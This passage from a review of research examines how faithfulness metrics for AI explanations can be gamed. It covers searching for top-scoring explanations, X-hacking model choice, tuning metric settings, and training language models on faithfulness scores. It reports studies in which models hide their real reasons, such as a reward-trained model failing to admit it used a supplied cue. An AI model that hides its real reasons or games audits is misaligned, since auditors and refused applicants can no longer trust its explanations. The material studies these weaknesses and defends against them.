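showing all three fields: 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33

The full account scores best, and Puli and colleagues prove that the highest possible EVAL-X score always goes to an explanation that does not encode. But if the rules allow only one field, the explanation that conceals c outscores the one that shows it. Audits usually limit length because people cannot use an explanation that lists everything. ROAR does worse, since it gives the concealing explanation its top score even without a limit. The theorem is consistent with the film-review result because those word lists only had to come within 10 per cent of the classifier's accuracy, not reach the optimum.

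Puli and colleagues also propose STRIPE-X, a score that accounts for how much the choice of features itself reveals. They prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one, and they used it to find encoding in a language model's explanations of film reviews. The proof covers the explainer's selection of features, but not attacks in which a wrapper alters the model during the test.

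F-Fidelity comes closer to that problem. The evaluator fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, and during the test deletes no larger a share of each input than was removed in fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues tested the metric by degrading a good explainer by known amounts, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics on images, text and time series. Ordinary deletion scores had sometimes ranked random explanations above accurate ones.

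Those tests used poor explainers, but a provider that has prepared its model for the audit is harder to deal with. Fine-tuning might weaken a planted reaction to missing words if the reaction is in the model's weights, but not if it comes from separate code in front of the model. The auditor would also need the weights and suitable training data to fine-tune the model.

More recent work has focused on comparing attribution methods fairly when no one is gaming the score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts perturbation scores for language models because some attribution methods leave more of the input's information in place than others. This adjustment removes an accidental advantage, but a provider could still train its model to recognise the test.

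### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, see nothing wrong with optimizing for the metric. Researchers usually design an explanation method around some idea of importance and then report how well it scores. Zhou and Shah ask why, if the score represents quality, researchers shouldn't search directly for the explanation with the highest score.

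Some metrics require no search. One deletes the top-ranked word and checks whether the label changes. Occlusion ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, so it is bound to do best on this metric. Another metric, infidelity, measures the squared error between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the actual change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the best attribution as the solution to a least-squares problem, and LIME already solves a very similar one.

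Comprehensiveness and masking sufficiency take more work to game. Zhou and Shah average each score over every possible explanation length, from no words to the whole text, so the score depends only on the order in which the explanation ranks the words. A 19-word sentence, the average in their data, has about 10^17 orderings, so they used beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best beginnings, extends each with every remaining word, again keeps the best 100, and repeats until all the words are ranked.

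They ran this on a model that classifies sentences from film reviews. They also tested whether the explanations were right, which requires knowing the answer, so they randomised the labels and inserted or substituted words that revealed the new label. A model trained on the altered texts had to rely on those words. The last column below shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, averaged over the six versions of this test. Masking sufficiency has the same sign as in the bank's audit, so higher is better.

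| Method | Comprehensiveness | Masking sufficiency | Sum | Planted words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | −0.020 | 0.720 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.682 | −0.033 | 0.649 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | −0.034 | 0.578 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | −0.044 | 0.481 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | −0.040 | 0.469 | 0.72 |
| Simple gradient | 0.327 | −0.108 | 0.218 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.218 | −0.212 | 0.006 | 0.20 |

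The search is fast enough that computing time would not deter a provider. It beat LIME on both scores and took 4.37 seconds, against LIME's 4.75. A version that kept only one candidate at each step took 0.38 seconds and still reached a sum of 0.697.

Zhou and Shah then looked for signs of Goodhart's law. The search had mixed results on metrics it had not targeted. Deleting words in the search's order changed the label after 25.2 per cent of the words, compared with 28.1 per cent for LIME. But the search did worse than LIME on the correlation between each word's rank and the effect of deleting that word alone (0.438 against 0.527). Zhou and Shah also added random noise to the rankings, in case the high scores came from the model reacting oddly to particular fragments. The search's comprehensiveness score fell a little faster than the other methods' scores but stayed higher. They concluded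 that the evidence "largely" dispelled the concerns and recommended the method to practitioners.

The planted-word results suggest a more cautious interpretation. The score separates random highlighting from serious methods, so it gives some information about faithfulness, but much less among the top-scoring methods. The search scored 0.071 higher than LIME but did not find a larger share of the planted words on average. Among lower-scoring methods, the simple gradient found more planted words than Integrated Gradients, even though its score was less than half as high.

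Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) apply the same approach to image models in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. They train a second network to rank pixels so that the model's output recovers as quickly as possible when the pixels are restored in that order. The model being explained stays frozen. They report higher faithfulness than competing methods on average, and good results on several metrics they had not optimised. They believe they are the first to directly optimise the curves that track this recovery, although Zhou and Shah's averaged scores amount to the same curves for words. As their title makes clear, they present the method as sound on the assumption that such curves measure something worth having.

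### When a searched explanation deserves its score

Hsia and colleagues accept optimisation in principle. They write that the purpose of a benchmark is to encourage efforts to raise the score within the rules, and point to image recognition, where lowering the error rate on a standard test required real advances. They differ from Zhou and Shah mainly over whether comprehensiveness and masking sufficiency are good enough to optimise. Zhou and Shah's argument holds only if the metric captures faithfulness and the model does not change once optimisation begins.

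The wrapper experiment is evidence against both. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 while the explanations and the film-review predictions stayed the same, so most of the score's possible range can reflect something other than faithfulness. The provider also produced the increase by changing the model, which Zhou and Shah never allowed in their experiments.

If the model is fixed, searching for the explanation looks fairly harmless. The search did about as well as LIME on the planted words, and an auditor could run it, so the provider would have no explanation to choose. Every bank's explanations would then score close to the highest its model allowed, and the score would no longer distinguish careful providers from careless ones. If the provider runs the search, it still has some choice. The quick and full versions differ by only 0.023, so several different rankings probably score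 almost equally well, and the bank could submit one that ranks the postal code low.

If the provider can change the model, an auditor's own search gives little protection. If the model's output collapses whenever the debt field is blank, the search would report debt as the main reason, because the test inputs show that pattern. Zhou and Shah acknowledge a similar risk. They cite the attack on LIME and SHAP, say that searched explanations may also be vulnerable to it, and advise studying the problem before deployment.

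The paper also notes that its planted-word test is its only evaluation that nobody can solve by searching, because the explainer does not know which words the researchers planted. A supervisor would find this test hard to copy. It involves altering the training data and training a new model, so it can show whether an explanation method is any good, but it cannot check the letters a bank has already sent about the model it actually uses.

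## Experiments on choosing among methods, models and metric settings

A provider can try to game an audit just by choosing an explanation method, a model and perhaps some metric settings from options that honest developers use every day. This leaves the auditor without the strong evidence of deceit that a hidden decoy model or a test detector in a bank's code would provide.

### Many explanations for one decision

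Bordt and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They explained its prediction for one person with four standard methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and attributions from DiCE, a counterfactual method. SHAP gave a large share of the attribution to age, while DiCE gave the largest share to capital gains.

Counterfactual explanations give developers even more to choose from. In the German Credit data, which describe each applicant with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual. A bank could tell an applicant either that borrowing less would have changed its decision or that repaying sooner would have, and both statements might be true.

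Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared the explanations that several counterfactual algorithms gave for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only the bank-account field, another changed only the field for other investments, and a third changed all 14 fields, including sex. Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider can bring any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms. This is trivially true here because the third explanation includes every feature, but a letter to the applicant listing 14 changes would look odd.

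The explanation also depends on which model the provider trained, even when the models mostly agree. On a set of diabetes records, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) whose predictions agreed in 94 per cent of cases. For a patient on whom the two models agreed, SHAP gave different attributions for each model. In the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy, so an applicant who followed the bank's advice could be rejected again if the bank had replaced its model.

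A reader also cannot judge a model from its explanations. On breast-cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

### Why an auditor might not detect the choice

Bordt and colleagues argue that a provider can exploit this variety without leaving evidence. They hold that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so each explanation method rests on its own choice of what to measure. On this view, an auditor can rule out methods that fail basic checks but has no standard for calling one of the rest more correct than another.

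The choice of model is also hard to challenge. Code review might expose a planted detector, but if the bank's neural network predicts well, an auditor has little basis for saying it should have had a different architecture. A provider that chose its method and model because of the explanations they produce could therefore submit the same paperwork as one that chose them innocently.

Bordt and colleagues assume more than their argument requires. Even if there were one true reason, an auditor who could not observe it would be in much the same position. But "undetectable" is too strong for an auditor who sees many letters. A bank that used SHAP for one applicant and a counterfactual for the next would leave a visible pattern, and Goethals and colleagues warn that such switches attract attention because the format changes. The demonstrations also show only that alternatives exist, not that any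 of them suits the provider.

### Choosing a model for its explanation

In X-hacking, an analyst trains many models and reports one that is accurate enough and has the desired explanation. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such a search succeeds. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result.

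They used 23 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each one, they trained a random forest with default settings and found the feature with the largest average absolute SHAP value. They aimed to find a model that was at least as accurate but in which that feature was not in the top three. They called any model that met the accuracy requirement "defensible".

Their simpler method used ordinary AutoML software, which automatically tries combinations of data preparation, model type and settings. They let it maximise accuracy for an hour per dataset and looked at the SHAP values afterwards. In about a third of the datasets, none of the models that were more accurate than the random forest displaced its top feature, while in a similar share almost all of them did. An analyst working with datasets of the second kind would hardly need to cherry-pick, since the random forest's explanation was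 the unusual one.

The second method searched for high accuracy and a low SHAP value at the same time. Within an hour it found a suitable model for 15 of the 23 datasets, and for 14 of those it took less than six minutes. A credit-approval dataset took 2 minutes 17 seconds, while German Credit took more than 55 minutes. These searches ran on a computing cluster, but they were short enough that the cost would not deter a bank. However, in 12-hour runs on the four most important features of each dataset, the search found no defensible model for 20 of the 92 features.

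Overlap between features explains much of the difference. Sharma and colleagues simulated datasets in which two features shared much of their information, and found that attribution could shift from one to the other without reducing the model's accuracy. Less attribution could shift as the shared information decreased. If a bank's income and postal-code fields overlap heavily, one model may rely on income and another on postal code while predicting defaults equally well. If all the features were independent, the bank could not shift the attribution without changing the model's accuracy.

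An explanation found this way may be entirely faithful. If the bank deploys the model that relies on income, a letter citing income describes that model correctly and should pass a faithfulness audit. The letter misleads only if readers infer that location has no influence, because income may be a proxy for location. A scientist, however, could mislead readers by presenting an accurate description of one model as a finding about the disease. In the heart-disease data, some models more accurate than the random forest reversed the apparent effect of height.

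Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. To detect it, they suggest that a reviewer train many plausible models on the same data and plot a histogram of their SHAP values. A reported value far in the tail would be suspicious. They do not test how well this check detects manipulation. A provider that expected the check could stop its search before reaching the tail, and one version of their search formula already subtracts a penalty for obviousness.

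### Choosing the metric's settings

The switch from noise to blurring that changed the winner on handwritten digits came from a larger search by Wickstrøm and colleagues. They allowed three sizes for the batch of pixels removed at each step, three kinds of replacement, and the option of rescaling the attributions first, for a total of 18 combinations, all based on common practice. For each of three attribution methods, they looked for settings that improved its score relative to the other two.

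The table shows the results on 500 chest X-rays. Lower scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a row, because a test with more steps appears to produce higher totals.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

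Every method comes first under some settings, although the margins in the last two rows are narrow. But on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, Saliency stayed first whichever method the researchers tried to favour. When they tried to favour Kernel SHAP, the gap narrowed from 3.79 to 0.45 at best.

They also tuned the settings for one method at a time, which cut LRP's score on the digits from 25.20 to 7.86. Some of that drop probably comes from using fewer steps in the test, so it is weaker evidence than a change in which method scores best.

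Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found similar instability among more than 15 attribution methods and proved that it occurs even in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose income has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, while debt has a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Replacing income with zero changes the output by 2 and replacing debt with zero changes it by 5, so an explanation that ranks debt first scores better. If the tester adds the same amount of random noise to either feature, income changes the output twice as much, so an explanation that ranks income first scores better. Both rankings are correct, because the first test measures how much each feature's current value contributes to the output, while the second measures how sensitive the output is to changes in each feature.

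Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a remedy called Mean Resilience Rank. The auditor ranks the methods under every combination of settings and averages the ranks, so the result doesn't depend on one combination alone. Across their four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, where lower is better. Saliency came last on every dataset, although it had the best score on three of them under the starting settings.

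Averaging makes it harder to win by choosing one favourable combination, but someone still has to decide which combinations to include. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier. A provider that helped write the list could add several variants on which its preferred method does well. The ranks also depend on which rival methods are compared, and the computation required grows quickly with each extra setting.

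### Metrics that disagree

A provider with a say in the choice of metric can also look for one that favors its explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that current metrics disagree on tabular data, such as the data in loan files. But in *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison on models that interpret documents, five metrics ranked explanation methods similarly, while two others had no correlation with the rest. Those two also looked unreliable in the study's other tests, so an auditor would have separate grounds for rejecting them.

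Pooling results from different tasks can also make metrics appear to agree more or less than they do. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduced a new metric and compared it with infidelity, the squared-error score. The rank correlation between the two was 0.12 across all datasets and models together, but 0.43 within a single dataset and model, which is the comparison a bank would make. The new metric's correlation with another established metric was 0.63 when pooled and 0.45 within a single dataset and model.

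*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two metrics for language models' written explanations gave opposite verdicts on 48 per cent of the cases in one dataset, averaged over four models. If each verdict were a coin flip, they would disagree on 50 per cent. In roughly two-thirds of the disagreements, the explanation passed the first metric and failed the second, so a provider allowed to choose the metric could pass more explanations by choosing the first.

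One response is to measure which metrics deserve trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the higher score to the more faithful of two explanations. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the study estimated this by comparing faithful explanations with random ones. A metric could do well on that test and still be easy to game, because a provider would submit a carefully selected explanation, not a random one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. That would stop a provider from publishing only its best result if the auditor fixed the list of metrics.

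### Motives, and the gain from reporting the best of several scores

Goethals and colleagues classify manipulation by whether it happens in the data, in the model, or when the provider generates the explanation. They focus on the last stage because the people who supply explanations may have no authority to change the model. These providers can switch to another technique, change a technique's parameters or implementation, or exploit randomness by rerunning it until it produces a convenient explanation.

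Goethals and colleagues also list three motives a provider may have: avoiding liability, promoting its beliefs and increasing its profits. A bank that hides discrimination is avoiding liability. A lender could promote its beliefs by giving welcome applicants easy advice, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, and telling unwelcome ones to double their income. All of this advice could be true of the model, so a faithfulness metric would not detect a problem. A recruiter could seek profit by telling rejected candidates to learn a programming language and showing them an advertisement for a course. Goethals and colleagues present these as scenarios and do not claim to have observed them.

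Rerunning a method is the simplest kind of selection, and a small example shows how much it can add to a score. Suppose that a bank runs LIME several times on one application and every resulting draft has a true comprehensiveness of 0.40. The test fills in deleted factors at random, so any one measurement comes out at either 0.30 or 0.50, with equal probability. The bank measures each draft once and reports the highest score. That score is 0.50 unless every draft happens to get 0.30, which for k drafts has a probability of (1/2)^k:

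expected reported score = 0.50 − 0.20 × (1/2)^k

With three drafts this gives 0.475, so the bank has gained 0.075 without improving anything. The table adds a second case in which the measurements have the same standard deviation, 0.10, but follow a bell curve, which allows rare large errors.

| Drafts tried | Two possible scores | Bell-curve scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.456 |
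| 3 | 0.475 | 0.485 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.554 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.651 |

The calculation assumes that the drafts' errors are independent. Drafts that name mostly the same factors would have similar errors, so the bank would gain less. In the bell-curve case, a correlation of 0.75 between the errors halves the gain.

An auditor can remove this inflation by rescoring the winning draft with fresh random replacements, which would bring its expected score back to 0.40. Rescoring does not correct errors built into the metric. If a draft scores well because the model gives odd outputs whenever a certain field is blank, it will score well again.

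### Fixing the choices in advance

Medical researchers often register a trial's main outcome before they collect the data, so they cannot pick a flattering one later. An auditor could likewise require a provider to commit to its choices before anyone calculates a score. The benefit depends on which choices the commitment covers.

Fixing the metric and its settings would prevent the kind of selection that Wickstrøm and colleagues demonstrated, but someone has to justify the chosen version. Shanklin and colleagues break each metric into three decisions: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that an explanation's purpose can settle some of these decisions and leave others open.

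Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which governs these notices, requires the stated reasons to describe the factors the lender actually scored, but it does not prescribe one method for selecting them. For example, a lender may select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those at or just above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 12 for credit history. If the averages for all applicants are 18 and 17, the shortfalls are 8 and 5, so income is the main reason. Using the second method, with averages of 14 and 18, the shortfalls are 4 and 6, and the main reason changes to credit history. A bank could try both methods on past refusals before deciding which to write into its procedures.

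Fixing the explanation method and its parameters removes another set of options. The commitment would have to include the random seed, the number that makes a random procedure repeatable. The auditor would have to supply the seed, because otherwise the bank could try many and commit to the best. Even then, as Bordt and colleagues point out, the provider controls the model and often the reference group. Goethals and colleagues want regulators to demand disclosure of the method and settings as a short-term measure, but accept that this "would not remove all potential for manipulation".

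The choice of model is the hardest to fix in advance, because a bank cannot sensibly name its final model before knowing how well it predicts. Sharma and colleagues think pre-registered plans could help if they covered the full range of models and settings that an AutoML search might try, but they did not test this. A bank could commit to a rule for choosing the model, such as deploying the most accurate one found in a set number of hours, and let no one calculate SHAP values until the search had ended. The bank would still influence the result through the fields and model types it included.

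A bank can also run every comparison in private before it registers the winner, because it already has its model and thousands of past applications. A medical trial, by contrast, has no results when researchers register it. Scoring only applications that arrive after registration would remove the part of the bank's advantage that came from luck, but not any systematic part. A method that ranked the postal code low for last year's applicants would probably do the same for next year's.

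## Language models trained to score well on faithfulness metrics

In the experiments described so far, a model made the decision and a separate method explained it. A language model can do both. For example, a bank could give a language model an applicant's file and ask for a decision with reasons. Those reasons would be a self-explanation. When the reasoning comes before the answer, researchers call it a chain of thought.

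Because the same weights produce the decision and the reasons, the bank's developers can train the model on the auditor's score. They would sample several explanations for each application, score them, and adjust the weights to make explanations like the high-scoring ones more likely. This training carries over to new letters, whereas a provider using a search like Zhou and Shah's has to repeat it for every letter.

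### Contextual and parametric faithfulness

Contextual metrics test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Four common ones alter the reasoning and ask for the answer again:

- Early Answering cuts the reasoning off before it reaches the answer.
- Filler Token replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols such as ellipses.
- Adding Mistake inserts an error into one step and lets the model write the rest.
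- Paraphrasing rewords the first part and lets the model write the rest.

If the reasoning is faithful, the answer should change after any of the first three alterations and stay the same after a paraphrase. Researchers can record whether the answer changed or measure how far the model's confidence moved:

score = probability of the original answer with the full reasoning − its probability after the alteration

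If a model gives a refusal a probability of 0.90 with its reasoning intact and 0.60 when ellipses replace that reasoning, the Filler Token score is 0.30. CC-SHAP, another contextual metric, works without changing the text. It uses SHAP to find which input words contributed to the answer and which contributed to the explanation, then measures how well the two sets of contributions match.

Parametric metrics test whether a model's reasoning reflects what its weights encode. Tutek and colleagues introduced the main one in 2025. The tester takes one step of the reasoning, such as "borrowers with this much debt often default", trains the model to unlearn the knowledge behind it, and checks whether the answer changes. The score can be the share of steps for which the answer changes.

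Both kinds of metric could miss a model's hidden use of a postal code. Unlearning tests only the knowledge that the reasoning states. A contextual metric could give a high score to a model that reads the postal code, writes a paragraph about debt to match it, and then relies on that paragraph to answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Explanatory faithfulness, which a refused applicant needs, means that the explanation reflects how the model decided.

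### Training on one metric and scoring on the others

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposed training a model on one kind of faithfulness and checking whether other kinds improve. If they did, that would suggest the model has a general ability to explain itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues ran a large experiment of this type in May 2026, using a framework called FaithMATE, and reported it in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They wanted to improve faithfulness, but a provider that wanted only a better score could use the same procedure.

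The experiment used three small open models (Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic. For each question, the researchers sampled several chains of thought and scored them on one metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the best-scoring chain (supervised fine-tuning) or to favour the best chain over the worst (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and scored the trained model on the other metrics. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so they used it only for scoring.

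They define gain transfer as the change in a metric that the training did not target:

gain transfer = score on the other metric after training − score on it before training

The table shows scores for Llama on OpenBookQA. Higher is better in the first three columns, and closer to zero is better for Paraphrasing.

| Trained on | Early Answering | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
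| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early Answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler Token | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
| Early Answering and Filler Token, merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

Training on the Adding Mistake metric nearly doubled its score but left the Early Answering score almost unchanged (a gain transfer of −0.002). Training on Filler Token raised the Early Answering score by 0.047, more than training on Early Answering itself did.

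Across all models and both datasets, training on one of the four alteration metrics raised the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. If training moved the other scores at random, about 72 would have risen. Training on Adding Mistake produced the fewest gains of the four on OpenBookQA (7 in 18 comparisons) but the most on LogiQA (14 in 18). It also lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases.

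Transfer between contextual and parametric metrics was more common. Training on a contextual metric raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. On LogiQA, Filler Token training achieved about 79 per cent of the gain from training on the parametric metric itself, while Early Answering training achieved only 23 per cent. Parametric training raised contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, excluding one fine-tuned Llama model. Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the better training target.

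The last row of the table matters most for gaming. The researchers added the weight changes from two trained models, with no further training, and the Early Answering score rose to three times its original value. They attribute this to the models' complementary strengths, but adding two similar changes also makes a larger change in the same direction, which could explain part of the rise. The merged model did worse on Paraphrasing than the untrained one, so an auditor who ran all four tests would have seen a mixed result.

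A provider would give up little accuracy for these scores. Accuracy rose in every configuration on OpenBookQA and in 17 of 30 on LogiQA.

If training a model to score higher on one faithfulness metric doesn't raise its score on another, the two metrics measure at least partly different things. If both tracked faithfulness perfectly, training that improved one would improve the other. This failure doesn't show which metric is wrong, or whether the explanations became more or less faithful, because no metric is known to be correct. Sun and colleagues say they did not try to verify the metrics.

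Even when gains on one metric transfer to another, the model's reasoning may also not have become more faithful. Early Answering and Filler Token both remove reasoning, so a model that became worse at answering without it would score better on both, even if the reasoning was misleading. In one example, Qwen originally chose a spa trip as good for health while arguing that spas might not improve health. After training, it cited the supplied fact that rest is good for health. The new reasoning fits the answer better, but that alone doesn't show that it describes how the model chose the answer.

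### Whether the metrics prefer the faithful explanation

Zaman and Srivastava tested all five contextual metrics above in the experiment where they planted Berlin or London as the capital of France. They report each metric's causal diagnosticity, which is how often it scored the faithful explanation higher. Guessing would give 0.50. The table shows the results for chains of thought on two of their four tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

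| Metric | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Multi-step questions, Qwen | Multi-step questions, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler Token | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

The Filler Token metric, one of the best training targets in FaithMATE, usually identified the faithful explanation for Qwen but usually missed it for Gemma, so a developer who trained Gemma on it might be selecting the wrong explanations. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric. It was significantly above chance in 5 of 8 measurements across the four tasks, though never by much. On the multi-step questions, no metric was significantly better than guessing.

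Some of the worst results in the study need careful interpretation. A metric that checks whether the explanation mentions an inserted word scored 0.000 throughout, but it gives only a yes or no, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Switching Filler Token from measured confidence to a yes-or-no verdict likewise cut its fact-checking score for Qwen from 0.824 to 0.008. Editing the models also did not always plant the intended facts. On an analogy task, the edited models gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs, so those scores are weak evidence about the metrics.

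### Explanation length and the words a test inserts

The inserted-word metric, known as the Counterfactual Test, is popular and very easy to game. The tester adds a word to the input and looks only at cases where the word changes the model's answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the explanation mentions the word. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model can score 100 per cent by repeating the whole input as its explanation.

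They formalize this by calling a metric gameable to a given score if some model can reach that score when the words it mentions have no statistical connection with the words that affected its answer. They prove that the Counterfactual Test is gameable to a perfect score. Correlational tests, which compare mentions of influential words with mentions of uninfluential ones, are gameable only to a score of zero.

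In a study of 75 models, Siegel and colleagues found a different weakness in correlational tests. The words inserted in these tests rarely change a model's answer. On one dataset, only 1.4 per cent of them changed the answer of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Because so few words are influential, mentioning harmless ones lowers the correlation much more than omitting influential ones, so short explanations score better. Instructing the Qwen model to be concise raised its apparent faithfulness.

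In an invented example, 14 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer. A short explanation mentions 50 per cent of these influential words and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, while a long explanation mentions 90 and 45 per cent. The gap between the two rates is 45 points for both explanations, but the correlation is 0.23 for the short one and 0.11 for the long one. If half of the inserted words were influential, the correlations would be 0.50 and 0.48. A provider that knew the test could raise its score just by asking the model for shorter explanations.

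Siegel and colleagues propose F-AUROC to remove this advantage. The tester asks for explanations of several lengths, plots the share of influential words mentioned against the share of harmless ones, and measures the area under the curve. Each explanation in the example would score 0.725 on its own. Within each model family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores than smaller ones.

A metric that resists the simplest trick may still be unsafe to train on. The tests insert only adjectives and adverbs, and Siegel and colleagues predict that a model trained on the score might learn to mention only those words. They did not train such a model or observe this behaviour. If the prediction is right, a bank's model could score well with letters that never mentioned a postal code, because the tests never insert one. They also warn that training for both faithfulness and human approval could produce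 explanations that are faithful except where people would object to the real reason.

### Rewards for explanations that read well

An experiment has found something close to what that second warning describes, though with a different reward. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) trained language models using reward models, which are separate models that predict how much people would like a response and do not measure faithfulness. They receive only the prompt and the response, much like an auditor who reads the bank's letters but cannot test its model.

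In one setting, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved maths problems with the solution in the prompt and an instruction not to use it. In the other, it filled in a pronoun in a sentence that mentioned an occupation, with an instruction to avoid gender stereotypes. The researchers ran each case again without the cue (the solution or the occupation). They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only with the cue and did not mention using it.

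When the reward model picked the best of 16 responses to each maths problem, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while the share of responses that admitted using the solution fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. The rise in accuracy overstates the problem, because selection also improved accuracy when the solution was absent, and the advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The pronoun results show the problem more clearly, because the effect of the occupation on stereotypical answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points.

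The researchers also trained the model with DPO on the reward models' preferences. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations when the model always chose its most likely next word.

| Training | Maths, 8B reward model | Maths, 27B reward model | Pronouns, 8B reward model | Pronouns, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
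| Reward with a notice if the answer changed | 24.5 | 28.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| Reward with a notice if the answer changed to match the cue | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

Ordinary training made a large difference in only one column, so the harm depends on the reward model. The last two rows show a remedy. If removing the cue changed the answer, the researchers added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the cue, so the reward model could take this into account. This reduced unfaithful explanations in most cases, but it required knowing which cue to test, as did the COMPAS comparison that allowed race.

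### Evidence that self-explanations help predict behaviour

Most of these experiments looked for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, descriptions of people from datasets on health, employment, income and similar subjects. Each model made a yes-or-no judgement and explained it. Five other models then predicted its judgement on a second case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

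normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model had a positive gain, from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The second case in each pair came from real records, which avoids the distorted inputs of most perturbation tests.

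A convincing guess about the model might also help with prediction, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that they contain some information the other models lack. But the replacement explanations still produced 88 to 95 per cent of the gain, so a provider could get most of this score using explanations from a model that had no information about the original beyond its answer.

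The average score also doesn't show that about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight ahead and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved into the men when the sexes were reversed. In the income data, by contrast, misleading explanations were no more likely than usual when someone's race, sex or age was changed.

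*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations, partly because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness would limit even a perfect predictor to a gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma-3-27B, two of the models they tested. The measured gains were about 35 per cent, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

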